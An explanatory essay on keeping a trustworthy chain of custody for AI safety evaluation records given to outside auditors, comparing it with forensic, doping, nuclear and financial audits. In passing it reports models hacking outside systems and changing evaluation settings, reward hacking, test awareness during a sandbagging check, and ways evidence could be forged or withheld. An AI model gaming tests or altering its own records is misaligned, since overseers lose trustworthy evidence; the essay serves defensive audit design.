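# Chain of custody for AI safety evaluation evidence handed to outside auditors

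## How forensic chain of custody works, and what an AI evaluation leaves behind

Chain of custody is the documented history of who collected a piece of evidence, who held it and passed it on, and who could have altered it. Police forces and forensic laboratories keep these histories so that a court can judge whether an item, such as a knife or hard drive, is the one officers found and whether it has changed since. The practice began with physical objects, but investigators now also apply it to digital files, which anyone with access can change without leaving a visible mark.

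People who check the safety of AI systems face a similar problem. An AI developer is the company that trains a model and usually owns or rents the machines it runs on. An evaluator, either the developer's own staff or an outside group, tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its users. An auditor is an outside party who judges whether the results support the developer's safety claims but does not control the developer's systems. The auditor works from an evidence file, which is everything the developer hands over in support of a claim. The developer is the party under examination, yet it has usually made the evidence, stored it and chosen which parts to show, whereas in a criminal case the police hold the evidence, not the accused.

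### One hard drive, from the scene to the courtroom

Suppose investigators search an office and find a computer whose hard drive may hold proof of fraud. ISO/IEC 27037, the international standard for handling digital evidence, divides their work into identification, collection, acquisition (making a copy) and preservation. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same process in more practical detail.

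Before anyone touches the machine, the investigators photograph the screen or note what is on it, including running programs. They then often collect the data in the computer's working memory before the drive, because that data disappears when the power goes off. If possible, one person acts as evidence custodian and is solely responsible for photographing and labelling every item and for recording who did what, where and when. The custodian tags the drive and seals it in an evidence bag with tape, so that nobody can open the bag without breaking the seal.

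A custody form travels with the evidence bag. Layouts differ between agencies, but each handover typically takes one line, which records the names and signatures of the people releasing and receiving the item, the date and time, the reason for the transfer, and the condition of the item and its seal. A reader can check that the person who received the item on one line is the person who released it on the next. NIST also recommends logging what each holder did to the evidence and every tool used to collect it, so that another analyst could repeat the work.

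Between handovers the drive sits in locked storage, where its data can still be lost or altered. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) advises evidence rooms to rely on an unpowered hard disk for less than two years, and an unpowered solid-state drive for less than one, before copying the data to fresh media. It also warns that some devices go into a standby mode in which outsiders can still reach them over a wireless network. Someone could then change the data on a bagged device without opening the bag.

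The analyst examines a copy of the drive. For evidence that may be used in a prosecution, NIST recommends a bit-for-bit image, which captures free space and the unused ends of storage blocks, where pieces of deleted files survive, as well as the visible files and folders that an ordinary backup would copy. Connecting a drive to a computer can change what is on it, so the analyst uses a write blocker, a device or program that lets the computer read the drive but not write to it. The analyst computes a hash of the original before copying and a hash of the copy afterwards. If the hashes match, the original goes back into storage. The analyst keeps one copy as a master, makes a working copy, and examines only the working copy. The analyst also records the drive's model, serial number and capacity, and the name and version of the imaging software.

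This procedure assumes that the original does not change. NIST advises against taking a full image of a machine in use, because its files and memory keep changing and the analyst has nothing fixed to compare the copy with. Much of the computing equipment used for an AI evaluation is in constant use by many people, for other purposes as well.

### What a hash is

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A program computes it by mixing every bit of the file, through fixed and public steps, into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one word or a terabyte of model weights. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the computation and get the same answer, but there is no practical way to recover a file from its hash except by guessing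 candidate files and hashing them.

There are more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share one. With SHA-256, the chance that an altered file happens to match the original is about 1 in 2^256, and nobody has published a matching pair. Older methods are now less secure. NIST's 2006 guide told federal agencies to use SHA-1. In 2022, Guttman and colleagues still accepted SHA-1 and the even older MD5 where necessary, but preferred newer methods because someone can prepare two versions of a file that share an MD5 or SHA-1 hash and swap them later.

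A matching hash shows that a file is the same now as it was when someone computed the first hash. That is useful and quite narrow. Guttman and colleagues list the ways around it, and two of them need no mathematics: change the evidence before anyone hashes it, or change it afterwards, compute a new hash and overwrite the old one. Against the first they recommend hashing as close to collection as possible. Against the second they recommend keeping the hash where people with access to the evidence cannot alter it, which can be as simple as emailing it to another department or printing it out. (They also mention hash chains, which link the hashes of successive files.)

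The second remedy requires someone other than the holder of the evidence. If a developer computes the hash and stores both the hash and the file, a match shows an auditor only that the developer's records agree with one another.

A hash mismatch does not prove tampering, because one flipped bit on an ageing disk also changes the whole hash. Guttman and colleagues suggest keeping backup copies and hashing a large file in blocks, so that a mismatch casts doubt only on the block that fails. Block hashes would suit model weights well, since developers commonly store a large model as many separate files.

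### What courts ask of the chain

In US federal courts, chain of custody is part of authenticating evidence. Rule 901(a), in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), requires the party offering an item to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what that party claims it is. This is a low bar because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could accept the claim. The jury then decides whether to accept it. *Thoughts on Melendez-Diaz* (2008), a post on a legal blog, objects to treating the chain as a technicality, since a bag of powder proves very little until someone has connected it to the case.

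Lawyers still dispute which facts the rule requires a party to prove, as *What Authentication Requires* (Johnson, 2025) explains. On one reading, the answer depends on how the party describes the item, and Johnson rejects the objection that this lets the party decide what to claim. The description matters for AI evidence because the same folder of test records can satisfy a modest one and fail an ambitious one. A party can easily authenticate the folder as "records of some safety tests", but calling it "the records of every safety test on the model now on sale" claims much more.

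State courts describe the standard in similar terms. *Requirement of Authentication or Identification*, a chapter on Missouri law, describes a "reasonable assurance" that the object is the one in dispute and that nobody has altered or substituted it. Lawyers rely on the chain most for items that look like others of their kind, such as a gram of white powder or a text file, because a witness can't recognise them the way they could recognise a pistol by its serial number.

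Courts usually admit evidence even when a signature is missing from its chain of custody. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the general rule that gaps in the chain "normally go to the weight of the evidence" and not to its admissibility. The prosecution need not call everyone who handled the item, and can choose which links are important enough to prove. This is sensible because most gaps come from haste, and a rule of exclusion would throw out sound evidence over forgotten initials. The opposing lawyer can still question the people who do testify and ask the jury to discount what they say. An AI auditor can also discount evidence with gaps instead of discarding it, but can't compel the developer's engineers to answer questions under oath, so a gap that a trial could explore may remain unexplained.

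Under Rule 902(14), which *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains, data copied from a device or file now needs no outside witness to authenticate it if a qualified person certifies the copy through a process of digital identification, usually by comparing hashes. The certificate covers only the step from original to copy, so the other side can still contest whether the original is trustworthy.

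*Melendez-Diaz* itself concerned a different kind of certificate, one that reported laboratory results. Prosecutors had convicted Luis Melendez-Diaz of cocaine trafficking partly on three sworn certificates from a state laboratory, which gave the weight of the bags and said the substance contained cocaine. The certificates did not name the tests, so at trial the defendant did not know which ones the analysts had run, whether they were routine, or how much judgment they involved. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had a right to question the analysts in person. It rejected Massachusetts's argument that neutral scientific testing left little to question, noting that law enforcement agencies ran most forensic laboratories, that an analyst answering a police request "may feel pressure" to favour the prosecution, and that some analysts had reported tests they never performed, a practice called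 dry-labbing. Some AI model release announcements similarly give a safety score without describing the method behind it.

That opinion also notes that courts readily admit records a business keeps to run itself, such as a ship's muster book, but are warier of records made for use at trial. The Court cited an accident report that a railway employee had prepared with a lawsuit in mind. By the same reasoning, a log that test software writes automatically for every run deserves more trust than a summary the developer writes for the auditor, even though the developer controls both.

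### The Massachusetts drug laboratory

The certificates in *Melendez-Diaz* came from the State Laboratory Institute of the Massachusetts Department of Public Health. Three years after the ruling, Governor Deval Patrick closed the institute's drug laboratory because one of its chemists, Annie Dookhan, had admitted tampering with samples.

The laboratory did have a custody system, and on paper a fairly good one. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014), an evidence officer scanned each sample's barcode into a database when a chemist took it, and both of them were supposed to initial a logbook. The two records could then check each other. In practice staff often skipped a step. For the years 2006 to 2012 the inspectors compared the two records and found these gaps:

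| What was missing | Samples |
|---|---|
| Chemist's initials in the logbook | 769 |
| Evidence officer's initials in the logbook | 294 |
| Both sets of initials | 81 |
| Every record of the sample going to a chemist and coming back | 196 |

The database showed when nobody had scanned a sample out, because the chemist's name was missing when an officer came to enter the test result. Officers noticed this several times and told their supervisor, who blamed a computer glitch and told them to type the name in. One officer sometimes left sticky notes in the logbook reminding chemists to sign for samples they had already taken, but nobody was assigned to find out why an entry was missing.

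Custody records exposed Dookhan's misconduct once, in June 2011, when colleagues found that she had tested 90 samples with no handover recorded in either the logbook or the database. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health later concluded that she had forged custody documents for them. Managers took her off testing, but the department's commissioner did not hear about it until December. She resigned in March 2012 and confessed to state police that August. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Summary of the Methodology for the Investigation of the Drug Laboratory* (2021) lists what she admitted to, including falsifying tests, dry-labbing, forging initials on quality control documents and inventing credentials.

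The courts took years to deal with the consequences. In January 2017, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2017) wrote that more than 20,000 defendants were entitled to a conclusive presumption of egregious government misconduct. It told prosecutors to list which of the cases, about 24,000 according to the Associated Press (2017), they could not or would not retry. The court's press release, *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017), gives the final count as 21,587 dismissed cases. That figure excludes about 16,000 convictions that the court dismissed in 2018 because of another chemist, Sonja Farak, at a laboratory in Amherst.

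Even if every gap in the table had been Dookhan's, the total would be 1,340 samples, against 21,587 dismissed cases. Samples and cases are different units and the years do not quite line up, but the handover records were probably in order for most of the dismissed cases. Those records could still be worthless as a guide to the result, because they show who had a sample but not what that person did with it. A chemist could sign a sample out, leave it untested on the bench, write "cocaine" and return it on time without leaving a gap in the chain of custody.

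Dookhan's workload was a better clue than the paperwork. Most chemists asked for about 25 samples at a time, but the evidence office often gave her 60 to 80, and as many as 119 in a day. Nobody tracked these numbers, although the database could have produced them. The laboratory's quality checks focused on whether the instruments worked and did little to test whether the chemists' results were right.

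The inspectors found no sign that any other chemist at the laboratory had cheated. They also found that when repeated tests of a sample gave inconsistent results, the laboratory had not disclosed them to prosecutors or defendants. This failure was unrelated to Dookhan's dishonesty. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General began retesting roughly 2,000 samples with inconsistent results, and recommended that laboratories disclose the results of every test they run on a sample.

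### What an AI evaluation leaves behind

An AI evaluation resembles the chemist's work more than the hard drive, because the evaluator produces the evidence by running the test rather than finding it at a scene.

Older evaluations consisted of asking a model a question and grading the answer. In current ones, the model often works through a task with many steps and can use tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the parts of such a test. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, connects it to tools, keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions. The evaluator sets a budget of time, attempts or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At the end, a scorer, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether the run succeeded. The test leaves several kinds of record,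 held by several parties.

| Item | What it holds | Who usually makes and keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | One test run each: the model's inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where available, its reasoning | The evaluator's software writes them; the developer may have the only full copy of the reasoning |
| Scores | The result of each run, and the totals | The evaluator computes them; the developer often decides which to publish |
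| Scoring code and rubrics | The rules that turn a transcript into a pass or a fail | Whoever designed the test |
| Prompts and settings | Instructions, harness version, tools, budget, safeguards switched on or off | The evaluator chooses most of them; the developer controls those on its own servers |
| Checkpoints | The model's saved weights at one moment in its training | The developer, nearly always alone |

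If the developer's own staff run the test, every item in the table starts out on the developer's side.

The score is the smallest of these items and the one most likely to reach the public, but it can mislead badly without the others. METR, an independent evaluation group, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes.

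Settings matter almost as much. When the UK government's AI Security Institute raised the token budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million, performance rose by up to 59% and was still climbing at the highest budget. It is therefore almost impossible to interpret a score without knowing the budget used.

An auditor who sees only a model's answers can also misread a good result, because the model's reasoning may show signs that it suspected a test. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead the developer to block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the comparison runs.

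A forensic laboratory can often retest a sample, as Massachusetts did with its 2,000 retests, but an AI evaluation is harder to repeat. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original test, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics, and acknowledges that this is often difficult. Even then, models vary from run to run, so a second run under the same settings can show whether the overall score is plausible but will seldom reproduce a particular transcript. A test run is in this way like a breathalyser reading, which the Supreme Court gave in *Melendez-Diaz* as an example of an analysis that nobody can repeat. Because the transcript is all that remains of the run, its custody matters more than that of a drug sample that can be tested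 again.

How much an outsider sees depends on the access that the developer grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access gives a full view of the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model for testing. The paper pairs each grade with an amount of background information, from minimal to comprehensive, to form three access levels, AL1 to AL3. It proposes these levels as a way to specify the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define.

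The time evaluators get with a model varies as much as the depth of their access. Some get none before release, and others get more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also describe the information evaluators receive about models as limited and often unverifiable.

For custody, the main benefit of any of these grades of access is that the outside evaluator has records the developer did not make. The evaluator's transcripts are good evidence of what it asked and what came back, but poor evidence of what produced the responses, because the developer runs the server and says which model is on it. Deeper access does not necessarily change this, because the controlled interfaces that Charnock and colleagues favour let an evaluator study a model's internals without holding the weights. An auditor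 who arrives after testing may have only the evidence file and no access to the model.

### Integrity, authenticity, completeness and validity

An auditor can put four separate questions to an evidence file, and a good answer to one is no help with the rest.

Integrity means that the evidence has not changed since someone sealed it. Suppose an engineer deletes the line in a transcript where the model tried to switch off its own monitoring. If the auditor received a hash of the transcript from the end of the run before the engineer made the edit, the auditor can detect the change because the edited file's hash will not match.

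Under Rule 901, an item is authentic if it is what the person presenting it claims it is. A developer might hand over transcripts labeled as coming from the model it is about to release when they actually came from a checkpoint two months older that refused dangerous requests more reliably. Every hash would still match, because the transcripts themselves were unedited.

Completeness means that the file contains every run and record relevant to the claim. If a model crosses the developer's danger threshold in two of twelve runs of a test for help with biological weapons, and the file contains only the other ten, the file is incomplete even though each of the ten may be intact and correctly labelled. The Massachusetts laboratory did something similar when it left out inconsistent results. Traditional custody procedure helps least with completeness, because it tracks an item only from the moment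 someone collects it and so has no record of items that nobody collected.

A test is valid if it measures what the claim is about. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biological weapons assessment built on questions about pathogens. A high score might show that the model can help make a weapon, or only that it knows general microbiology well. Custody records cannot settle which is true, but they can preserve what a reviewer needs to investigate. METR's reviewers had to examine individual runs before they could halve their estimate for GPT-5.4.

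## Who could alter the evidence before the auditor sees it

The auditor's first task is to list everyone who could have interfered with the evidence file and decide which of them to trust. The trust boundary is the line between the people and systems the auditor must trust and those the auditor can check. Its position depends mostly on which records the person who might cheat cannot control, and little on how honest anyone seems.

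If a developer claims that its new model refused all 200 requests for help with a cyberattack, an auditor can trace one of those runs from start to finish to see which steps can be checked and which must be taken on trust. Somebody chose the model and settings, the model produced an answer, software saved it, somebody graded it, and somebody included that run in the evidence file and perhaps left another out. At each step, the auditor asks who could have acted differently and whether a record that person couldn't alter would reveal it. If only the developer holds such records, the auditor is trusting the developer for that step.

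Developers will not always explain who had access to the evidence. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a way to grade the independence of audits of AI agents. Under one sensible rule, if a company will not disclose which components its system shares with the auditor's, the auditor may not assume that the two are independent. An auditor can similarly count anyone whose access to the evidence is unexplained as someone who could have altered it.

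### Six actors and what each could do

| Actor | What it could change, omit or invent | When | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Which tests take place, which results enter the file, which model the file claims to describe | Before testing and at handover | A release date, investors, avoiding regulation |
| Individual staff | Transcripts, scores, settings and labels; results for tests nobody ran | Any time before an outsider holds a copy | Deadlines, workload, hiding a mistake |
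| Model under test | Its answers and stated reasoning; any files or settings it can reach | During the run | A higher score, or an aim that passing the test would serve |
| Cloud operator | Stored files, clocks, system logs, the software underneath the test | During the run and in storage | Protecting a large customer or its own investment; hiding a fault |
| Outside evaluator | The difficulty of the test, the number of attempts, the grading, the wording of the report | During testing and writing | Keeping access and contracts, or the publicity that an alarming result brings |
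| Auditor | Its own copy of the file, what it chooses to examine, its opinion | After handover | Fees from the developer, or a name for toughness |

A developer's leadership can usually shape the evidence without editing any files, for example by scheduling the outside test for the week before launch or limiting it to English. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

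Staff get their own row because they can deceive their managers as well as the auditor. Annie Dookhan did so for years at the Massachusetts drug laboratory. A chief executive's signed assurance covers only what the chief executive knows, so it doesn't cover any change that an engineer with write access to the log store made without their managers' knowledge.

The model being tested may be able to alter the evidence, a risk with no counterpart in a police evidence room. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI, five of its agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An auditor should therefore ask what the model could write to during a test, just as they would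 for an employee. If the harness stores transcripts in a folder that the model's tools can write to, the auditor can't treat them as a fully independent record of what the model did.

A cloud operator controls the machines that run the developer's software. It could restore an old copy of a disk or reset a clock, and the developer might not notice. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also have a stake in the outcome, since each has invested in AI developers whose models it hosts. An operator is still less likely to tamper with evidence than a developer's employee with a password, because an operator caught doing so would lose its other customers' confidence.

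Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, and usually for money. The forum post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* describes people at evaluation groups who worry about losing access if they speak out. That evidence is anecdotal, but the incentive to avoid upsetting the developer is clear without it. An evaluator who wants a mild result can give the model weak tools or a small budget and then truthfully report that it failed, without falsifying anything.

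The auditor could also alter the evidence. It could lose a folder or mix up two versions and then accuse the developer of an omission, so the developer should keep a hash of exactly what it sent. Auditors also increasingly use AI models to read long transcripts, and a model from the same family as the one under test is likely to miss the same things. Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

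Ghanem and Al-Bander also work out who could alter a record undetected under different arrangements. If the record is an AI agent's own account of what it did, anyone can change it, including the agent. Logs kept by the company that provides the agent will expose changes by the agent, but that company and whoever runs the machine can still rewrite them. Neither can do so unnoticed once an outside witness holds hashes of the signed records, although the company could still invent a record before signing it. Detecting an invented record requires hardware that attests to what it ran, and a successful attack on the hardware would defeat that check too.

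### Where the comparison with police evidence fails

An AI auditor cannot seize a model the way police with a warrant seize a computer in a fraud case. In 2025 the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains why their owners strictly control access to the weights. A custody form would therefore list the developer as the first custodian, where it would normally list the police officer.

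A developer that dislikes its first results can also run the evaluation again. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 10% of runs. A batch of ten runs has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of being clean, meaning that it contains no dangerous help. A developer that runs five batches has about an 88% chance of getting at least one clean batch. It could hand over only that batch, and every transcript would be genuine and every hash correct. The developer need not be dishonest to do this, because engineers fix bugs in the test harness between batches and may sincerely believe that only the last batch is valid.

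Physical tampering tends to leave marks, such as a tear in a sealed bag or the wrong pen pressure in a forged signature. An edited text file contains no such marks, because every copy of a character is identical. Anyone who controls the machine can also rewrite the file's dates. Investigators sometimes catch digital forgers through traces elsewhere on the system, such as a forgotten backup, but an auditor who receives only a folder of transcripts cannot search that system.

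Finally, the AI system could itself make the evidence misleading by changing its behaviour when tested, which a bag of powder cannot do. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of both deception and recognising a test could appear benign during evaluations and behave differently once in use. Custody procedures would not catch this, because the transcript would accurately record what the system did during the test.

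In other respects AI evidence is easier to protect than physical evidence. A transcript can be copied exactly at almost no cost, so two organisations can each hold a full copy and detect a change to either one by comparing them. With physical evidence, only one laboratory can hold the original sample, and a forensic chemist uses up part of it with each test.

An auditor with access to the model can also rerun the test and compare the overall rates. If the model in the example above gives dangerous help in 10% of runs, the chance that the auditor sees none in 50 fresh runs is about half of one percent, so rerunning the test would probably expose a lucky batch. This assumes that the developer supplies the same model and that it behaves the same way in the auditor's runs.

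### Doping control and the bottles at Sochi

Other inspectors have worked for decades with evidence that the inspected party holds or hosts. In doping control, an athlete's urine goes into two bottles, A and B. The laboratory tests bottle A and keeps bottle B sealed so it can check a disputed result. Bottle B's cap is supposed to be impossible to remove without visible damage.

Russia hosted the anti-doping laboratory for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and international staff worked there during the day. The *McLaren Report* (2016), from law professor Richard McLaren's investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), describes how Russian officials bypassed both the seals on the sample bottles and the international staff. Much of its account comes from Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of Russia's anti-doping laboratory in Moscow, who took part in the scheme.

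A protected athlete photographed the number on the bottle and sent the photo to officials. When the sample reached the laboratory, Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who ran sample registration, filled in the usual custody paperwork and then put the athlete's B bottle in his lab coat pocket. Around midnight he passed both bottles through a hole drilled in the wall of the secure area. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, took the B bottle away and returned it up to two hours later with the cap off. Rodchenkov's team poured out the urine and replaced it with clean urine that the athlete had supplied before the Games, adding salt or water to match the density recorded on the collection form. The bottles went back through the hole, and the day staff, who had no part in the swap, tested the clean urine in the morning.

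McLaren's experts never learned how the FSB opened the caps, but they showed that someone could remove and reuse one. They found tool marks inside the caps of all 11 B bottles they examined. They had picked these bottles at random from a list of 95 samples drawn up largely from suspicions about particular athletes, so the bottles are a poor guide to how common swapping was. Of 40 A samples they tested, six contained more salt than a healthy human body produces. Together, the tool marks and the salt strongly support Rodchenkov's account. McLaren's second report added two samples from female ice hockey players that contained male DNA.

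An AI developer could similarly swap the model being evaluated. An outside evaluator sends its questions to the developer's server, the developer routes them to a better-behaved checkpoint, and the evaluator records the answers in good faith. The developer could match the version name and response times that the evaluator expects, just as the team at Sochi matched the density on the form. However, a text file would not carry physical signs of the swap, such as scratches on a bottle cap.

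The sequel in Moscow is an even closer parallel because it concerned computer records. WADA wanted the Moscow laboratory's database so it could identify athletes whose positive tests had disappeared. According to WADA (2021), the Russian authorities refused for years to hand it over, saying the records were sealed for a criminal investigation. In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, on condition that WADA received authentic data. A WADA team copied the database in January 2019.

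In *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport found that somebody had deliberately altered the data before WADA's team arrived and kept altering it while the team was copying it. Among the alterations, WADA listed deleted backups, backdated files and commands selectively removed from the logs. Somebody had also planted messages that framed Rodchenkov for extortion and cleared Kudryavtsev. Russian representatives blamed system malfunctions and human error, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative (2019). Honest AI developers will sometimes give auditors the same explanation, and it will often be true.

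The sports site FasterSkier reported that a whistleblower gave WADA a version of the database in October 2017, and that investigators found differences between it and the version they later collected. Without the earlier copy, the investigators' work would have been much harder. For AI logs, the equivalent is a copy or hash that leaves the developer when the run ends, before anyone asks for the records. Having an auditor watch an engineer copy the files is a poor substitute, as the WADA team found.

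The rules made RUSADA answerable for delivering authentic data even if somebody else interfered with it, so WADA did not need to argue that RUSADA itself had altered anything, and never did. A contract could make a developer answerable in the same way, so the auditor would not have to prove whether an employee, a contractor or the cloud operator had edited a log.

### Nuclear safeguards and the inspector's own camera

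The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The material stays on the operator's site and inspectors visit only occasionally, so the agency leaves its own equipment there. By an older IAEA count, this includes more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The chapter *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) states that such a device must run without failure while inspectors are away, for example for three months, and record data in which they could detect falsification.

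The traditional seal is a wire loop that closes inside a small metal cap with unique markings on its inner surface. An inspector cuts the seal off and takes it to headquarters for comparison. According to the IAEA, a newer version made of aluminium and polycarbonate has patterns that inspectors can check on the spot. The cameras have tamper-indicating housings, their own batteries and cryptographic protection for the footage. The agency supplies each device and knows what an untouched one looks like, so it does not have to rely on the host's word.

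None of this stops a host that is willing to be caught interfering. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon reactor complex, then expelled the inspectors. Iran stopped giving the IAEA footage from some of its cameras in February 2021, and removed 27 cameras in June 2022. The IAEA knew about each step at once, as the equipment was meant to ensure, but it could not recover what it had missed and never re-established a full account of Iran's centrifuge production.

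An AI auditor could copy this arrangement by placing its own recording software between the model and the evaluator's harness and keeping the signing key. The developer could still switch the recorder off, so the auditor and developer should agree in advance how the auditor will treat gaps in the record. Inspectors can also seal only the rooms they know about, and this limit is especially important for AI because a trustworthy recorder on one test server would not capture tests the developer ran on another.

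### Financial audit and the missing money at Wirecard

Company accounts are also evidence prepared by the party being examined. To check a cash balance, an auditor writes to the bank. Auditing standards require the auditor to control this exchange, so the company authorises the bank to reply but does not carry the letter or the answer. The method needs no special technology, and it works because the bank keeps its own record and usually has no reason to lie about it.

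Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its total assets. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for three years relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank OCBC directly whether the money was there. By the next audit the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks told EY that the documents showing the balances were fakes and that Wirecard was not a customer. Within days Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

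EY had some grounds for calling it an elaborate fraud involving many parties around the world. One of the Philippine banks said that a junior employee appeared to have fabricated a certificate, so even a direct reply can be false if the auditor writes to the wrong person. Auditors need to find the bank's address themselves rather than take it from the client. Still, the basic failure was that a document about the bank's records reached the auditor through the people it was meant to check.

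If an AI auditor accepts an outside evaluator's report as an attachment to the developer's email, the developer could have altered it. The evaluator should send its report and transcripts directly to the auditor, and the auditor should confirm the sender's identity through a separate channel. The cloud operator could likewise send its own usage records. But AI evaluation has few third parties that can confirm records the way a bank confirms a client's balance to a financial auditor. Where the developer's staff run the tests on the developer's machines, there may be no third party with a record to confirm.

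### How likely is outright fabrication?

The frauds above may overstate the risk that AI developers would fabricate safety results. Doing so would expose a company to fraud claims from investors and customers, and to scrutiny from regulators who might otherwise have left it alone. It would also usually take several people, any of whom could talk. Rodchenkov went to the *New York Times*, and Pav Gill, a lawyer who had worked for Wirecard in Singapore, gave documents to the *Financial Times*. The Sochi scheme was exposed even though a sports ministry and a security service were behind it. An AI company whose engineers can find another job within a week would have trouble keeping such a secret.

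The company can also leave out a bad result, which takes fewer people than forging a good one, and the person responsible can usually find an innocent reason for it. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information about AI evaluations rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. A company also has no need to forge evidence if it has made no precise claims, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't typically make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

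Honest mistakes can also make evidence misleading. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that people should read AI safety evaluations as carefully as any other scientific experiment, asking what somebody measured and which claims that supports. Mistakes can also happen during recording. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification service that hashed public web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, it had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its own limit. Each hash was correct for the part the service had read, but would have misled anyone who took it for a hash of the whole page. A harness that cuts off long transcripts would unintentionally cause the same problem.

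I would not rely too heavily on the deterrents, though, because we only know about the frauds that were exposed, and those took a long time to come out. The Sochi Games were in February 2014 and Rodchenkov's account appeared in May 2016, by which time an AI model would be several generations out of date. Wirecard's managers carried on for years despite criminal law, regulators and a sceptical press. Fabrication doesn't always require a conspiracy either, since Dookhan worked alone.

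For most evidence files, auditors should expect missing runs, wrong labels and overconfident interpretations more often than forged transcripts, and divide their time accordingly. Some protections against forgery are still worth using because they take little effort and also catch mix-ups, such as sending records directly to the auditor and storing a hash of them outside the company on the day of the test. Special hardware and permanent recorders are far more expensive, and make most sense where a false pass could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

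## Recording and sealing the evidence as it is produced

A hash can only expose changes made to a record after the hash was computed, so evaluators need to decide where the recording software runs before they decide how to seal its output.

### Where to put the recorder

In a typical run of a hacking test, the harness sends a prompt to the model server, the model replies with a command, and the harness runs that command in a test environment and sends back the result. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. Recording software can copy the exchange at several points.

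The easiest place to record evidence is inside the test environment, next to the harness, where the recorder can capture every step in order. But the model's tools often run there too, so the model may be able to alter the record. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that all three accepted a forged transcript entry as a message from the user when they resumed a session. In practice, investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*).

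Another option is a gateway, a program that every outgoing tool call from the agent must pass through. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends one because recording inside the agent's own software works poorly when that software may be faulty or modified by an attacker. The gateway records the time, tool, operation and outcome of each call. It doesn't need to inspect prompts or reasoning, so an auditor might learn that the model scanned a network but not what it was trying to do. Someone also has to match each call to a step of the agent's work, which the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes as a drawback of recording at boundaries in general.

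The model server holds the exact prompts and replies, and often the only full copy of the model's reasoning. It can't show whether a command worked or how the scorer graded the run, and the developer's staff control everything it writes.

Finally, someone else can run a separate collector that receives copies of the records. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, describe such a design for coding agents, in which the log store and the signing key sit where the agent's tools cannot reach them. The collector can take events from the harness or sit on the network path as a proxy. If the developer runs the harness and the harness supplies the events, even an auditor's own collector stores only the developer's account of what happened. A proxy copies the traffic itself, but it misses any call that takes another route.

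| Recording point | What it captures best | Who can still write false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the test environment | The order of steps and the results of commands | The model, the evaluator's staff, anyone who administers the machine |
| Tool interface | Commands and their outcomes | Whoever runs the gateway; the model only if it breaks in |
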